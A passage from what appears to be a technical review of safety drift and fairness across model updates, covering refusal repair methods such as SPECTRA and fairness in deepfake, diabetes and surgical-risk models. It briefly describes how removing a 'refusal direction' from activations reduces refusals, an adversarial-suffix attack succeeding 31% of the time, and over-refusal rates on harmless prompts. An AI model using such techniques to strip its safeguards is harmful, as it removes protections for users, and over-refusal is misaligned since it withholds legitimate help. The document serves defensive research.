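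A badly calibrated repair can make a model less safe and less useful. In SafeTune's clinical case study, an uncalibrated repair cut the refusal rate to 13.5% and clinical accuracy to 20.7%. A developer should therefore try several repair strengths and test the repaired model as a new candidate, checking its medical skills as well as its refusals.

Merging also did worse than replay in tests by Alssum and colleagues. The merging method they used, MagMax, compares how far each weight moved from the base model during safety training and during training on the new task, and keeps the larger change. Harmful compliance with MagMax was 16.0% after maths training and 9.3% after code training, compared with 0.5% in both cases for the replay method DER. The code score with MagMax also fell from 20.7% to 14.6%. Safe LoRA, which projects an update onto directions associated with safety, left harmful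 compliance between 24.4% and 72.4% when 10% of the training data was harmful.

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, use a direction in the model's activations instead. They average the original model's activations on harmful prompts, subtract the average on harmless ones, and call the result *r*, the refusal direction. They check that removing it makes the model refuse less and adding it makes the model refuse more. Their repair, SPECTRA, then changes selected grids of weights in the updated model so that an output *h* becomes

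*h* + *α*(*r* · *Ph*)*r*,

where *P* keeps only the part of the output that lies in the directions most active on harmful prompts. Suppose *r* has length 1 and *α* is 0.5. If the part of a harmful prompt's output that *P* keeps has a component of 2 along *r*, the repair adds 1 to the refusal signal. For a harmless prompt with a component of 0, it adds nothing. It would also add nothing for a harmful prompt if the update had completely erased the signal, so it can strengthen a weakened refusal but not recreate a lost one.

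They applied SPECTRA to published medical, legal and financial versions of Llama-2 and to medical and financial versions of Gemma-2. They report that the models became substantially better at refusing harmful requests and kept their specialist knowledge, with almost no change in how often they refused harmless requests. An early test on the medical Llama model used a simpler form of SPECTRA without *P*. Before the repair, the model complied with none of 100 plain harmful requests, so a developer who tested only those would have seen no need for a repair. But an attack that adds an optimised string of text to each request succeeded 31% of the time before the repair and 4% afterwards.

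The next update may also undo a repair. Seth and colleagues cite a study in which light fine-tuning brought back dangerous behaviour that a model had supposedly unlearned. Unlearning, which trains the model against harmful examples, is a different kind of repair, but developers should repeat the safety tests after every update whichever repair they used.

### Why the results are hard to compare

There are more than thirty methods for preventing or repairing safety drift, and Seth and colleagues note that researchers typically test each one on their own damaged model with their own judge. Results for the same method can therefore differ widely between studies. Alssum and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both tested Lisa, an older method that alternates between safety and task training while limiting how far the weights move. Both fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama-2 model on harmless school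 maths, but harmful compliance with Lisa was 0% in the first study and 26.3% in the second. Maths scores after ordinary fine-tuning also differed, at 24.8% and 70.8% respectively. The first team used LoRA on a base model that it had made safe itself, while the second changed all the weights of Meta's chat model. A method with a lower harmful-compliance score in one study is therefore not necessarily better than a method with a higher score in another.

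The language models in the experiments detailed above had 2 to 9 billion weights, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method might work differently on much larger ones. Companies with large private models control the weights, so they could use any of these methods, but they can't assume the same results. Even among small models, medium-gradient selection left three times as much harmful compliance in Llama-3.1 as in Qwen3.

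### Refusing harmless requests, and missing harmful ones

Alssum and colleagues also measured over-refusal in models trained on data that was 10% harmful. They used harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

| Method | Harmless prompts refused after maths | After film reviews | After code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.3% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
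| Distillation (LwF) | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| DER | 14.4% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Lisa | 18.0% | 8.5% | 23.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning looks best here only because it left the model refusing almost nothing. DER's extra refusals may come from replaying harmful prompts, or the model may already have been refusing these requests before the update. We can't tell which, because the comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning. The refusal rates would also be lower for everyday requests, because few of them look dangerous.

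Bach and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. Peng and colleagues tested general instruction-following, which could stay good even if the model refused more questions on sensitive subjects. SafeTune reports refusals of 1,000 prompts that sound alarming but are harmless separately from its main refusal rate. Replay could include such prompts as well as harmful ones, as the original safety training did.

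To test safety in specialised fields, Chhabra and colleagues used an existing set of harmful medical requests and built their own sets for law and finance. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 2,000 candidates for each field, and the team selected 201 legal and 142 financial prompts by hand. These tests are closer to the requests a specialised model will receive, but they still count refusal as success. Refusal is often the wrong goal for the loan model described earlier, which justified decisions by sex or religion. When a bank employee asks it to assess an ordinary application, it should do so using lawful criteria. A repair that only restores refusals could leave the model still justifying decisions by sex or religion, so the developer also needs to test its loan decisions.

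## What sequences of updates do to different groups

The loan model became more biased after a single update. A deployed model may go through dozens, so a developer needs to know whether a group's performance losses build up, level off or disappear over time. Three recent studies measured this for deepfake detectors, a diabetes model and surgical risk scores, and all three found changes for particular groups that did not show up in overall performance. Other researchers have concluded that continual learning can make models fairer. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team divided its data and measured fairness.

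### Eleven generators in order of date

Developers have to keep updating deepfake detectors, because a detector trained on fakes from one image generator often misses fakes from the next. In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 11 sets of fake and real faces, in the order the fakes became public, from January 2019 to September 2023. During training, the detector learned only whether each face was real or fake. The test images also had labels for gender, age group and skin tone (on a ten-tone scale), so the team could measure each group's results after every update.

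They compared six continual-learning methods with two reference models, one trained at every step on all the data so far and the other trained only on the newest set, which is called naive training. EWC penalises changes to important weights. DER++ adds the true labels of stored examples to the replay method DER, and GradMatch stores examples whose gradients best match those of the full data. S-Prompts, PINA and SOYO keep the main network frozen and learn small add-ons, called prompts, for each generator. For each new image, these three methods predict which generator's prompts suit it best.

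After the last update, average accuracy over all 11 sets was close to 99% for the model trained on everything, about 93% for SOYO, and about 88% for DER++ and GradMatch. Accuracy under naive training had fallen to 46.6% by the fifth set and recovered only modestly. Judged by these averages, SOYO is the best choice when retraining on everything is impossible.

The next table covers only the first generator. It shows the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best-served and worst-served groups, averaged over five training runs. The last column combines gender with three bands of skin tone.

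| Training | Skin tone | Age | Gender | Gender and skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 7.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 10.5 |
| All data so far | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Naive | 41.4 | 10.4 | 11.9 | 32.0 |
| EWC | 45.7 | 10.9 | 8.6 | 30.3 |
| DER++ | 28.8 | 21.5 | 2.9 | 23.3 |
| GradMatch | 23.1 | 22.1 | 3.3 | 24.2 |
| S-Prompts | 28.6 | 16.6 | 1.9 | 19.1 |
| PINA | 53.1 | 11.0 | 1.7 | 22.8 |
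| SOYO | 54.7 | 13.7 | 1.2 | 20.1 |

SOYO had the best average accuracy of the six methods but also the widest gap between skin tones. This is possible because some tones are too rare to affect the average much. On this test set, SOYO's performance deteriorated most on two of the lightest tones and the darkest one.

The 54.7-point gap is easy to misread, though. The prompt-based methods start from a different model, so the 7.0 in the first row is not SOYO's starting value. The gap also depends entirely on the two most extreme of the ten tones. On Das and colleagues' other three measures (demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds), SOYO treated skin tones more equally than naive training did. Its equalized-odds score, where 0 is perfect equality, was 0.231 against 0.445. That score averages every group's distance from the overall rates, so poor results for one tone out of ten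 affect it much less than they affect the gap.

Whether continual learning "intensifies unfairness", as the paper's subtitle claims, depends on the comparison. Six methods, four measures and four ways of grouping people give 96 results for the first generator. All 96 are worse than the score before any update, but 76 are better than under naive training, and 16 of the 20 exceptions concern age. The methods therefore usually did less damage than naive training, but still far more than a developer should accept. Training on all the data kept most gaps close to their original size, which suggests that the damage comes from losing the old data rather than from anything in the new data.

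A team also can't judge these gaps by measuring forgetting. With DER++, accuracy on the third set fell by only about 6 points, yet the accuracy gap between age groups grew most on that set. With naive training, accuracy fell by more than 50 points on the first set and by about half as much on the ninth, but fairness deteriorated almost equally on both.

On some sets, DER++ also came closer to demographic parity between age groups while the accuracy gap between them grew. Demographic parity requires only that a detector flag the same share of faces in each group. A detector that flags half of the faces in each of two groups meets it perfectly, even if it is right 95% of the time in one group and 60% in the other. The second group would still get many more false alarms, missed fakes or both.

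### How much under-representation explains

Small groups might do worse simply because the detector is trained on few examples of them. To test this, Das and colleagues tracked each group's share of the training data and compared it with how well one method of each type protected that group.

The replay method examined was GradMatch, which stores 3,000 images. Each group's share of this memory closely followed its share of the data so far, so a group with 1% of the data would have about 30 stored images across all the generators. Here, the model clearly gets less practice on old examples from under-represented groups.

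SOYO matched less than 50% of faces with the three darkest skin tones to the right generator's prompt, compared with 50–60% of those with the three lightest, although the dark tones were more common in the training data. Children were as scarce as seniors, but SOYO matched their faces as accurately as those of adults. The matching depends on which faces the network represents as similar, so SOYO can still do badly on a common group if its faces resemble those from another generator.

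EWC protects the weights with the highest Fisher information, calculated over a whole dataset. The team also calculated Fisher information for each group alone and compared it with the values for the whole dataset. Low similarity means that the weights a group depends on get little protection. Similarity was lower for light and dark skin tones than for the more common medium tones. But it was higher for women with dark skin, about 12% of the data, than for women with medium skin (about 34%) or men with dark skin (about 19%).

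Group size therefore explains the replay memory results but only part of the others. The evidence is correlational, because the team did not test whether filling the memory with equal numbers of examples from each group would close the gaps. They also traced only one method of each type.

A network can also learn a shortcut, such as judging an image by its background, that works for most people but fails for some. Lee et al., in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that standard continual-learning methods can carry this kind of bias from earlier tasks to later ones and vice versa, and that the bias accumulated over longer sequences of tasks. Performance for a group that the shortcut fails could therefore drop a little more with each update.

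### Retraining only on recent patients

Some developers retrain a model only on the latest batch of data. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a model that predicts high-risk weeks for young people with type 1 diabetes. It used four public datasets with about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20. A week was high-risk if blood glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours on more than three occasions.

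The team divided each dataset into six batches by date, with each patient in only one batch, and compared four strategies. The first left the original model unchanged. The others retrained it on the latest batch, on a random sample from all earlier batches, or on everything. The random sample was the same size as an average batch, to separate the effect of using recent data from the effect of using less data. The model was a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs.

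In the table, AUC is the chance that the model gives a random high-risk week a higher score than a random low-risk one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The next four columns give the difference in true positive rate between two groups, in percentage points. Arbitrariness is how much the predictions for a week vary when the team trains the model on different random resamples of the data.

| Retraining | AUC | Sex | Age | Caregiver's education | Household income | Arbitrariness |
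|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59–0.62 | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 | 0.10–0.11 |
| Latest batch | 0.60–0.61 | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 | 0.11 |
| Random sample | 0.64–0.65 | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 0.09–0.10 |
| Everything | 0.64–0.65 | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 | 0.07–0.08 |

Bilionis and colleagues write that retraining on only the latest batch of data "consistently" widened disparities. Compared with retraining on all the data, it produced larger gaps by age, education and income, but a smaller gap by sex. Leaving the model unchanged produced the largest gaps by sex and education.

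The random sample was about as small as the latest batch, but it matched the AUC of the full data and had smaller gaps for three of the four groupings. For this model, having patients from many periods mattered more than having many patients or recent ones. The amount of data did matter for stability, because only training on all the data substantially reduced arbitrariness.

### Predictions that change for no clear reason

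Two models can be equally accurate and still disagree about many patients. Bilionis and colleagues compared the models that performed nearly best after each full retraining, and found that any two of them typically disagreed on 20–32% of predictions. In those cases, whether a family gets a warning depends on which of several equally good models the developer happened to choose. Disagreement generally fell as data accumulated, though it rose slightly in one dataset. The models' AUC was only 0.65, so many predictions were close to the decision threshold, and stronger models might disagree less.

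Flips between one version and the next were rarer, at 0–7% of predictions, but some groups had more than others. A participant's predictions counted as unstable if they flipped in more than a fifth of the updates, which here meant at least once. Predictions were unstable for 4.2% of older participants and 1.3% of younger ones. The other differences were smaller: 5.2% of female and 4.2% of male participants, 5.4% of those in lower-income and 3.6% in higher-income households, and 5.1% of those with less educated and 4.4% with more educated caregivers.

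If half of the 496 participants were female, the difference between the sexes would be two or three people. The direction was the same for all four groupings, but a study this small can't establish how large the differences are. Some flips may have corrected mistakes, so a group with more flips was not necessarily harmed more. But a family that gets a warning one month and none the next, despite similar glucose readings, has reason to trust the system less.

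### When an update only adjusts the probabilities

Recalibration is a smaller kind of update that corrects a model's predicted probabilities without retraining the rest of it. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied how recalibration affected different groups, using data from 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals from 2013 to 2023. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict death, readmission or pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and measured the models' performance every quarter for the next ten years.

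A monitoring program checked calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, for all patients together. When calibration got worse, the program chose a correction. It recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The team then compared these models with the 2013 originals, by sex and for Black and White patients.

A simple recalibration uses the same formula for everyone:

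new log-odds = *a* + *b* × (old log-odds),

where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose an update cuts everyone's odds of readmission by a quarter. A patient with a 10% risk then has one of 7.7%. The readmission model called patients high-risk above 8.8%, so everyone whose old prediction was between 8.8% and 11.4% would lose that label. A group with many patients in this range would see more decisions change than other groups, even though the formula makes no distinction between them.

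Updating affected overall performance more than it affected the gaps between groups. The accuracy of the original pneumonia model declined faster for Black patients than for White patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both but did not close the gap that had opened. The accuracy gap between women and men grew in all three original models. Updating reduced this gap to near its initial size in the readmission model, slowed its growth in the model for deaths and had no effect on it in the pneumonia model.

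The original pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed stable for women, so the gap between them narrowed and the model looked fairer. Recalibration improved calibration for both sexes, but more for men, which left a wider gap than in the original model. The update would look harmful if judged by the gap alone.

Which group is worse off can also depend on the measure. In 2013, the readmission model's accuracy was 9.6 points higher for women than for men, but its true positive rate was 13.8 points lower. Readmission was less common among women, so a model could be right about most of them while missing many who were readmitted. Updating restored the model's overall accuracy and calibration, but its true positive rate across all patients ended up lower than at the start.

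Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and did not adjust for the many comparisons they made. Only 9% of the operations were on women, and other racial groups were too small to analyse. The study is still the best evidence here of what happens to groups in ordinary clinical use, because of its size and length. It can't show how full retraining would have affected those groups.

### Why some studies find that continual learning helps

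*Domain-Incremental Continual Learning for Mitigating Bias* (Churamani, Kara and Gunes, 2021) found that continual learning clearly improved fairness. The team trained a network to recognise seven facial expressions, first on photographs of men and then on photographs of women. They defined fairness as the lowest group accuracy divided by the highest, so 1 is perfect. The table includes Synaptic Intelligence, a method much like EWC.

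| Training | Accuracy, men | Accuracy, women | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, then women, with no protection | 59.6% | 71.4% | 0.834 |
| Everyone together | 70.4% | 74.6% | 0.944 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 71.8% | 72.5% | 0.990 |
| EWC | 72.3% | 74.4% | 0.972 |
| Replay | 72.2% | 77.8% | 0.928 |

In this experiment, the old task was recognising men's expressions, so a method that prevented forgetting also protected men. Das and colleagues object that real data do not arrive one demographic group at a time. In their own experiment, each task mixed people from many groups, and a method could preserve average accuracy on an old generator while losing accuracy for some groups. The two results are compatible because continual learning tends to preserve whatever the developer defines as the old task. It reliably protects a group only if that definition includes the group's results.

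Replay was more accurate than Synaptic Intelligence for both men and women, but its fairness score was lower because women gained more. A developer who chose by that score would pick the model that was less accurate for both groups.

In *Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging*, Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues (2024) used a more realistic sequence, teaching a chest X-ray classifier new diseases in five steps. They measured gaps in the true positive rate between patient groups. In their preferred method, pseudo-labelling, the old model labels the new images for the diseases it already knows, and the new model trains on those labels too. On one dataset, the gap between patients under 20 and those over 60 was 14.8 points when the model learned all the diseases at once, and 6.1 points with pseudo-labelling.

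But the AUC was also lower, at 0.69 instead of 0.78. With no protection against forgetting, the AUC was 0.55 and the age gap only 1.4 points. A model that is close to guessing can perform almost equally badly for all ages, so Ceccon and colleagues disregard the fairness results of such weak models. On a second dataset, learning everything at once favoured older patients by 2.4 points, while pseudo-labelling favoured younger ones by 4.3. The team concludes that fairness is unpredictable in this setting, which is closer to the deepfake results than to a claim that continual learning helps.

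They also averaged the gaps over all diseases, keeping their plus and minus signs. If a model detects one disease 10 points more often in men and another 10 points more often in women, the average gap is zero. Pseudo-labelling's gap of 0.1 points between the sexes could therefore hide larger gaps for particular diseases.

In *BM-CL*, Mansilla, Echeveste and colleagues (2025) tried to correct a biased model without levelling down (closing the gap between groups by making results worse for the better-served ones). They first trained a model normally and identified the groups with below-average accuracy. They then trained it again on the same data with a method that favours those groups, adding EWC or distillation to preserve performance for the others. On pictures of birds, celebrity photographs and chest X-rays, they reported better results for disadvantaged groups without losses for advantaged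 ones.

The second stage needs a group label for every training example, and no new data arrive between the stages. The experiments therefore support using continual-learning methods for deliberate correction. They do not show that the same methods protect groups when a developer adds new data and has no group labels, as in the deepfake experiment.

### Language models

There is little evidence about language models. All the studies above concern image classifiers or clinical predictors, and none tracks how a language model's results for speakers of different languages or dialects change over a series of updates. The closest results, for the loan model and for the medical model of Shen and colleagues, each cover only one update. Das and colleagues cite work by Fatemi and colleagues (2023) on improving gender fairness in language models without catastrophic forgetting. That aim is closer to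 that of Mansilla and colleagues than to measuring what routine updates do.

The refusal rates in the earlier sections are averages over sets of prompts, so they don't show whether refusals weakened more in some languages than in others. Replay might make such differences more likely. If a replay memory of 250 examples, the size Alssum and colleagues used for maths, had the same mix of languages as the original safety data, it would hold only two or three examples in a language that made up 1% of that data. That might be enough if refusals learned in English carry over to other languages, or far too few if they don't. To find out, a developer would have to test refusals and accuracy separately in each language after every update.

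## Why small groups lose, and training methods that protect them

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so each group's gradient counts in proportion to its share of the data. A language that makes up 1% of the training data therefore has little influence on an update, even before accounting for replay. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) calls the result representation disparity, meaning high accuracy overall but low accuracy for a minority.

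Suppose a model has to give everyone the same number. The right answer is −1 for group A, which supplies 90% of the data, and 1 for group B. If training minimises the squared error, the model settles on −0.8, where the loss is 0.04 for A and 3.24 for B. Each example from B has a gradient nine times as large as each example from A, but A has nine times as many examples, so the two groups' gradients cancel and training stops. If training minimises the absolute error, every example's gradient is the same size, so the model settles on −1, as it would if B weren't in the data.

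A neural network can often avoid this compromise. If the input shows which group a case belongs to, as a sentence shows its language, the network can learn a different answer for each group, but it needs enough examples of the small group.

### When new data work against a group

A group can also lose because of the content of the new data. A training step raises a group's loss if the group's gradient has a negative dot product with the gradient of the new data, which means the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting* (Park, Kim and Whang, 2024) shows this with a model that had learned two classes and then learned a third, which resembled the second. The third class's gradient was at 127 degrees to the second's and 88 degrees to the first's. Accuracy fell for the second class and stayed stable for the first.

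They also prove that a step widens the difference in loss between two groups if the dot product is positive for the better-served group and negative for the worse-served one. Suppose the groups' losses are 0.3 and 0.5, the dot products are 2 and −3, and the step size is 0.01. The losses become 0.28 and 0.53, so the difference grows from 0.20 to 0.25. The proof uses the same small-step approximation as before, which Park and colleagues found inaccurate at the start of a task and much more accurate later. Group size does not appear in the condition, so a large group can lose this way too. This may be one reason group size explained only part of the losses in the deepfake experiment.

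Replay restores some of the old group's influence, but only if the store contains examples from that group. A store of 100 randomly chosen examples has a 37% chance of containing none from a group that makes up 1% of the data. The problem gets worse as tasks accumulate and each one gets a smaller share of the store.

Choosing typical examples to store does not necessarily help. Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2023), in *Sustaining Fairness via Incremental Learning*, trained a model on handwritten digits whose background colour usually indicated the digit in training but not in the test. In the easiest version, final accuracy was 81.7% when the stored examples were chosen at random, and 80.7% and 80.5% with two methods for choosing representative examples. The difference is small, but they suspect that those methods chose examples by colour. A more direct solution is to reserve space in the store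 for each group. Park and colleagues keep 32 examples per group, which requires the developer to know which group each example belongs to.

### When badly served users leave

A model's errors can also change the data for its next update. Someone whose accent a speech recogniser keeps misunderstanding may stop using it and so stop supplying recordings. Hashimoto and colleagues model this with one equation for each group:

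users next round = (users now) × (share who stay) + (new users).

As the model's loss on a group rises, a smaller share of that group's users stay. After each round, the developer retrains the model on data from the remaining users, so a shrinking group also has less influence on training.

The next table uses illustrative numbers. Group A starts with 800 users and gains 80 each round, while group B starts with 200 and gains 20. Each group's error rate is half the other group's share of all users, and that fraction of its users leaves each round. In the first round, B's error rate is 40%, so it keeps 120 of its 200 users and gains 20, which makes 140.

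| Round | Users in A | Users in B | B's share | Error, A | Error, B | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 200 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 40.0% | 84.0% |
| 1 | 800 | 140 | 14.9% | 7.4% | 42.6% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 820 | 100 | 10.9% | 5.5% | 44.5% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 856 | 76 | 8.1% | 4.1% | 45.9% | 92.5% |

Group B has lost more than half of its users and gets worse results, yet overall accuracy has risen by 8.5 points. More than half of that rise comes from the change in who uses the product. Developers should therefore track both the model's accuracy for each group and how many people in each group keep using it.

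Groups that start out equal can also become unequal. In the example with answers of −1 and 1, a model that answers 0 treats two equally large groups the same. But if one group happens to grow slightly, the next model's answer moves towards that group's answer, so more of its members stay. If the share who stay is *e* to the power of minus the squared error, a small lead grows by about 10% per round. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated a classifier for two groups that began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. In most runs, one group's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds of retraining.

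The model assumes that people can leave and that errors drive them away. This is more plausible for a keyboard app than for a hospital's risk score, because patients don't usually choose the hospital's software.

### When the model shapes its own labels

A hospital model can distort its future data even if no patient leaves. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the model refers 120 of them to a specialist. If the hospital records the disease only after a referral, its data show a rate of 12% instead of 20%. A model retrained on those records learns to treat the other 80 patients' symptoms as harmless, and becomes even less likely to refer people like them. This problem is called selective labelling, where a model's decisions determine which cases get a reliable label. A lender has the same problem, because it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.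 Cursor's editor has a milder version, because it gets feedback only on the suggestions it shows. The hospital could correct its data by fully testing a small random sample of the patients the model did not refer.

Some developers train a new model on the old model's predictions, as in the pseudo-labelling of chest X-rays described earlier. Lian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Agnostic Continual Learning for Sustainable Group Fairness*, use only the predictions in which the model is confident. This removes many errors but can also reduce a small group's share of the training data. For example, if a group makes up 10% of cases, and the model is confident about 40% of that group's cases and 80% of the others, the group makes up only 5.3% of the new training data. Lian and colleagues warn that training across very different tasks can produce wrong and unfair predictions that spread through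 later updates.

### Training for the worst-served group

If the developer knows each person's group, it can minimise the highest group loss instead of the average loss. Training then alternates between adjusting the model to reduce a weighted sum of the groups' losses and raising the weights of groups with high losses. Suppose a large group and a small group have weights of 0.90 and 0.10 and losses of 0.2 and 0.8. Adding 0.1 times each group's loss to its weight gives 0.92 and 0.18. Subtracting 0.05 from both gives 0.87 and 0.13, which add up to 1 again. The small group's weight keeps rising as long as its loss stays higher.

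Bertran and colleagues tested worst-group training on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds against backgrounds of water or land. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background. With ordinary training, accuracy was 57% for the worst-served group and 99% for the best-served. Worst-group training raised the lowest accuracy to 78% but reduced the highest to 94%.

Critics of fairness methods worry about levelling down, where the gap between groups shrinks because the better-served groups get worse results. An objective that penalises the gap can reward this. Worst-group training doesn't, because it counts only the highest group loss. But it also doesn't protect the other groups until one of them becomes the worst-served. Mansilla and colleagues' method, described earlier, adds that protection.

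People who already use a model may care more about whether the update makes it worse for them. Bertran and colleagues' group-referenced method therefore minimises

the largest value, over all groups *g*, of (candidate's loss for *g*) − (incumbent's loss for *g*).

Suppose the incumbent's losses are 0.2 for group A and 0.8 for group B, and the candidate's are 0.4 and 0.7. Worst-group training concentrates on B, whose loss is still higher, while the group-referenced method concentrates on A, because the update made A's results worse.

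The next table shows how accuracy changed when Bertran and colleagues added data from one group to an ordinarily trained model's training set and retrained it. Each cell gives the change, in percentage points, for the group that fared worst and the group that fared best, averaged over the choice of added group. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, each treated here as a group.

| Retraining method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CIFAR-10 |
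|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | −4.7, +7.9 | −3.7, +7.7 | −7.7, +5.0 |
| Worst-group loss | −7.9, +53.1 | −5.8, +18.3 | −6.5, +6.0 |
| Group-referenced loss | −1.5, +24.2 | −3.6, +10.3 | −5.0, +6.9 |

The group-referenced method is meant to keep every group from doing worse than under the incumbent, but on every dataset at least one group still lost accuracy. The method minimises the largest increase in loss on the training data, which does not guarantee that every group's accuracy will hold on new data. It also improved the most neglected CelebA group much less than worst-group training did. Worst-group training suits correcting an unfair incumbent, while the group-referenced method suits updating one that already serves every group acceptably.

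### When the developer does not know the groups

Many developers have no group labels. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (2026) points out that privacy or legal constraints often make them unavailable or forbidden. A later section covers the rules on using them.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) works without group labels by protecting every possible group above a certain size. The developer chooses *α*, the smallest share of the data that a protected group may have. Hashimoto and colleagues then minimise

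*C* × √(average of max{0, loss − *η*}²) + *η*, with *C* = √(2(1/*α* − 1)² + 1).

They prove that no group with a share of at least *α* can have an average loss above this total. Training ignores every example whose loss is below a threshold *η* and weights the others by how far their loss exceeds it. If *η* is 0.5, examples with losses of 0.2 and 0.4 have no influence. An example with a loss of 1.5 gets 2.5 times as much weight as one with a loss of 0.9, because it exceeds the threshold by 1.0 rather than 0.4. The developer tries several thresholds and keeps the model with the lowest total.

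In the simulation of two initially equal groups, DRO kept accuracy at about 80% and prevented the collapse. Accuracy was 75% even for a group that made up 1% of the data. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that a group's share of users stays above *α* if losses stay low enough in every round, although they say this condition is hard to check in practice.

They then tested DRO on text autocomplete. They trained simple word predictors on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, mixed in different proportions. Crowd workers retyped tweets in one of the two dialects with a predictor's help and reported how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using it. The team used 1,000 of these responses to simulate repeated retraining. DRO raised the minority dialect's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, while the figures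 for the majority dialect fell slightly.

This is better evidence than a purely invented simulation, but nobody left a real product. The workers also didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were typing. Their comments suggest they especially liked having slang completed, so people who use the dialect every day might have reacted differently.

DRO can mistake noise for a disadvantaged group. With the threshold at 0.5, a mislabelled example with a loss of 3.0 gets more than six times the weight of a real minority example with a loss of 0.9. An attacker could also submit bad examples, which is a particular risk for models that learn from public use. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether a method can resist such examples while still protecting unknown groups. They also call DRO unsuitable for loans, criminal justice and admissions, because high-loss cases may not belong to the groups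 that have historically suffered discrimination.

*Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* proposes NPAD, a newer method that also trains without group labels. Whichever method developers use, they still need group labels for some cases to find out which groups benefited. Testing requires far fewer of these labels than training would, and developers could ask volunteers to provide them.

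### Choosing new examples that do less harm

Another remedy, based on gradient conflict, is to give less weight to the new examples that harm a struggling group. Suppose an update has two examples whose gradients have dot products of 2 and −3 with the group's gradient. With equal weights, the average dot product is −0.5, so the group's loss rises. Halving the second example's weight makes the average (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25, so the loss falls.

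Park and colleagues' method, fairness-aware sample weighting (FSW), does this for many groups at once. At the start of each pass through the data, it:

1. measures each group's loss and gradient, using the new data and the replay store;
2. calculates each new example's gradient, using only the last layer to save time;
3. predicts how each possible set of weights between 0 and 1 would change the groups' losses;
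4. chooses the weights that minimise (average difference between groups' losses) + *λ* × (loss on the new classes);
5. trains on the weighted new data and the store.

The predicted losses change in proportion to the weights, so standard linear programming software can find the best weights. This took a few seconds for about 12,000 examples. Most of the weights were close to 0 or 1, so FSW mainly selects examples and discards the rest.

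Park and colleagues compared FSW with other methods on five image, text and survey datasets. The next table shows results for coloured digits, grouped by background colour, and a drug-use survey, grouped by gender. The gap is the average difference, in points, between a group's accuracy and the accuracy for everyone in the same class. iCaRL and WA are continual-learning methods that do not address fairness, and FaIRL is Chowdhury and Chaturvedi's method.

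| Method | Digits, accuracy | Digits, gap | Drug survey, accuracy | Drug survey, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data together | 94.4% | 10.8 | 44.2% | 17.9 |
| New data only | 44.9% | 1.6 | 35.7% | 12.5 |
| iCaRL | 80.2% | 36.5 | 44.4% | 19.0 |
| WA | 91.6% | 14.0 | 40.8% | 13.4 |
| FaIRL | 41.1% | 11.8 | 35.4% | 6.0 |
| FSW | 90.9% | 11.9 | 40.6% | 7.7 |

FSW combines good accuracy with a small gap, but its weighting contributes little to this on the coloured digits. When Park and colleagues weighted all the new examples equally and changed nothing else, the gap was 12.6 points, compared with 11.9 with FSW's weighting. Most of FSW's advantage over iCaRL on these digits must therefore come from other parts of its training. The weighting helped more on plain digits, where it reduced the average difference in error rates between classes from 5.1 to 3.2 points and raised accuracy from 91.2%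 to 92.5%. This result contradicts the paper's statement that improving fairness inevitably lowers accuracy.

The formula in step 4 allows levelling down, because it rewards equal losses across all groups but protects average performance only on the new classes. Developers using FSW should add a limit on each old group's loss.

### Removing group information

FaIRL is meant to prevent a model from using group membership at all. Part of the network, the encoder, turns each input into a list of numbers called its representation. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to separate the groups using those numbers, while the encoder is trained to make this difficult. Chowdhury and Chaturvedi measure separation as the number of bits needed to store all the representations together, minus the number needed to store each class separately, allowing a certain error. If two equally common classes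 lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the allowed error is 1, the difference is 0.21 bits. If both classes lie at (1, 0), the difference is zero.

The encoder maximises

(separation of the new classes) − *β* × (separation of groups in new data) − *γ* × (change in the stored examples' representations) − *δ* × (separation of groups in stored data).

The third term prevents forgetting and the fourth stops group information from returning. Every new and stored example needs a group label.

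Chowdhury and Chaturvedi tested FaIRL on short biographies of people in 28 professions, with the model learning about five professions at each stage. After the last stage, the typical difference in true positive rate between men and women was 6.1 points with FaIRL and a random store, against 9.5 with iCaRL. FaIRL was less accurate, at 95.1% against 97.7%. Two other fairness methods that trained on all the data at once reached 99.9% accuracy with a difference of only 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the lack of old data still reduced accuracy and widened the gap between men and women.

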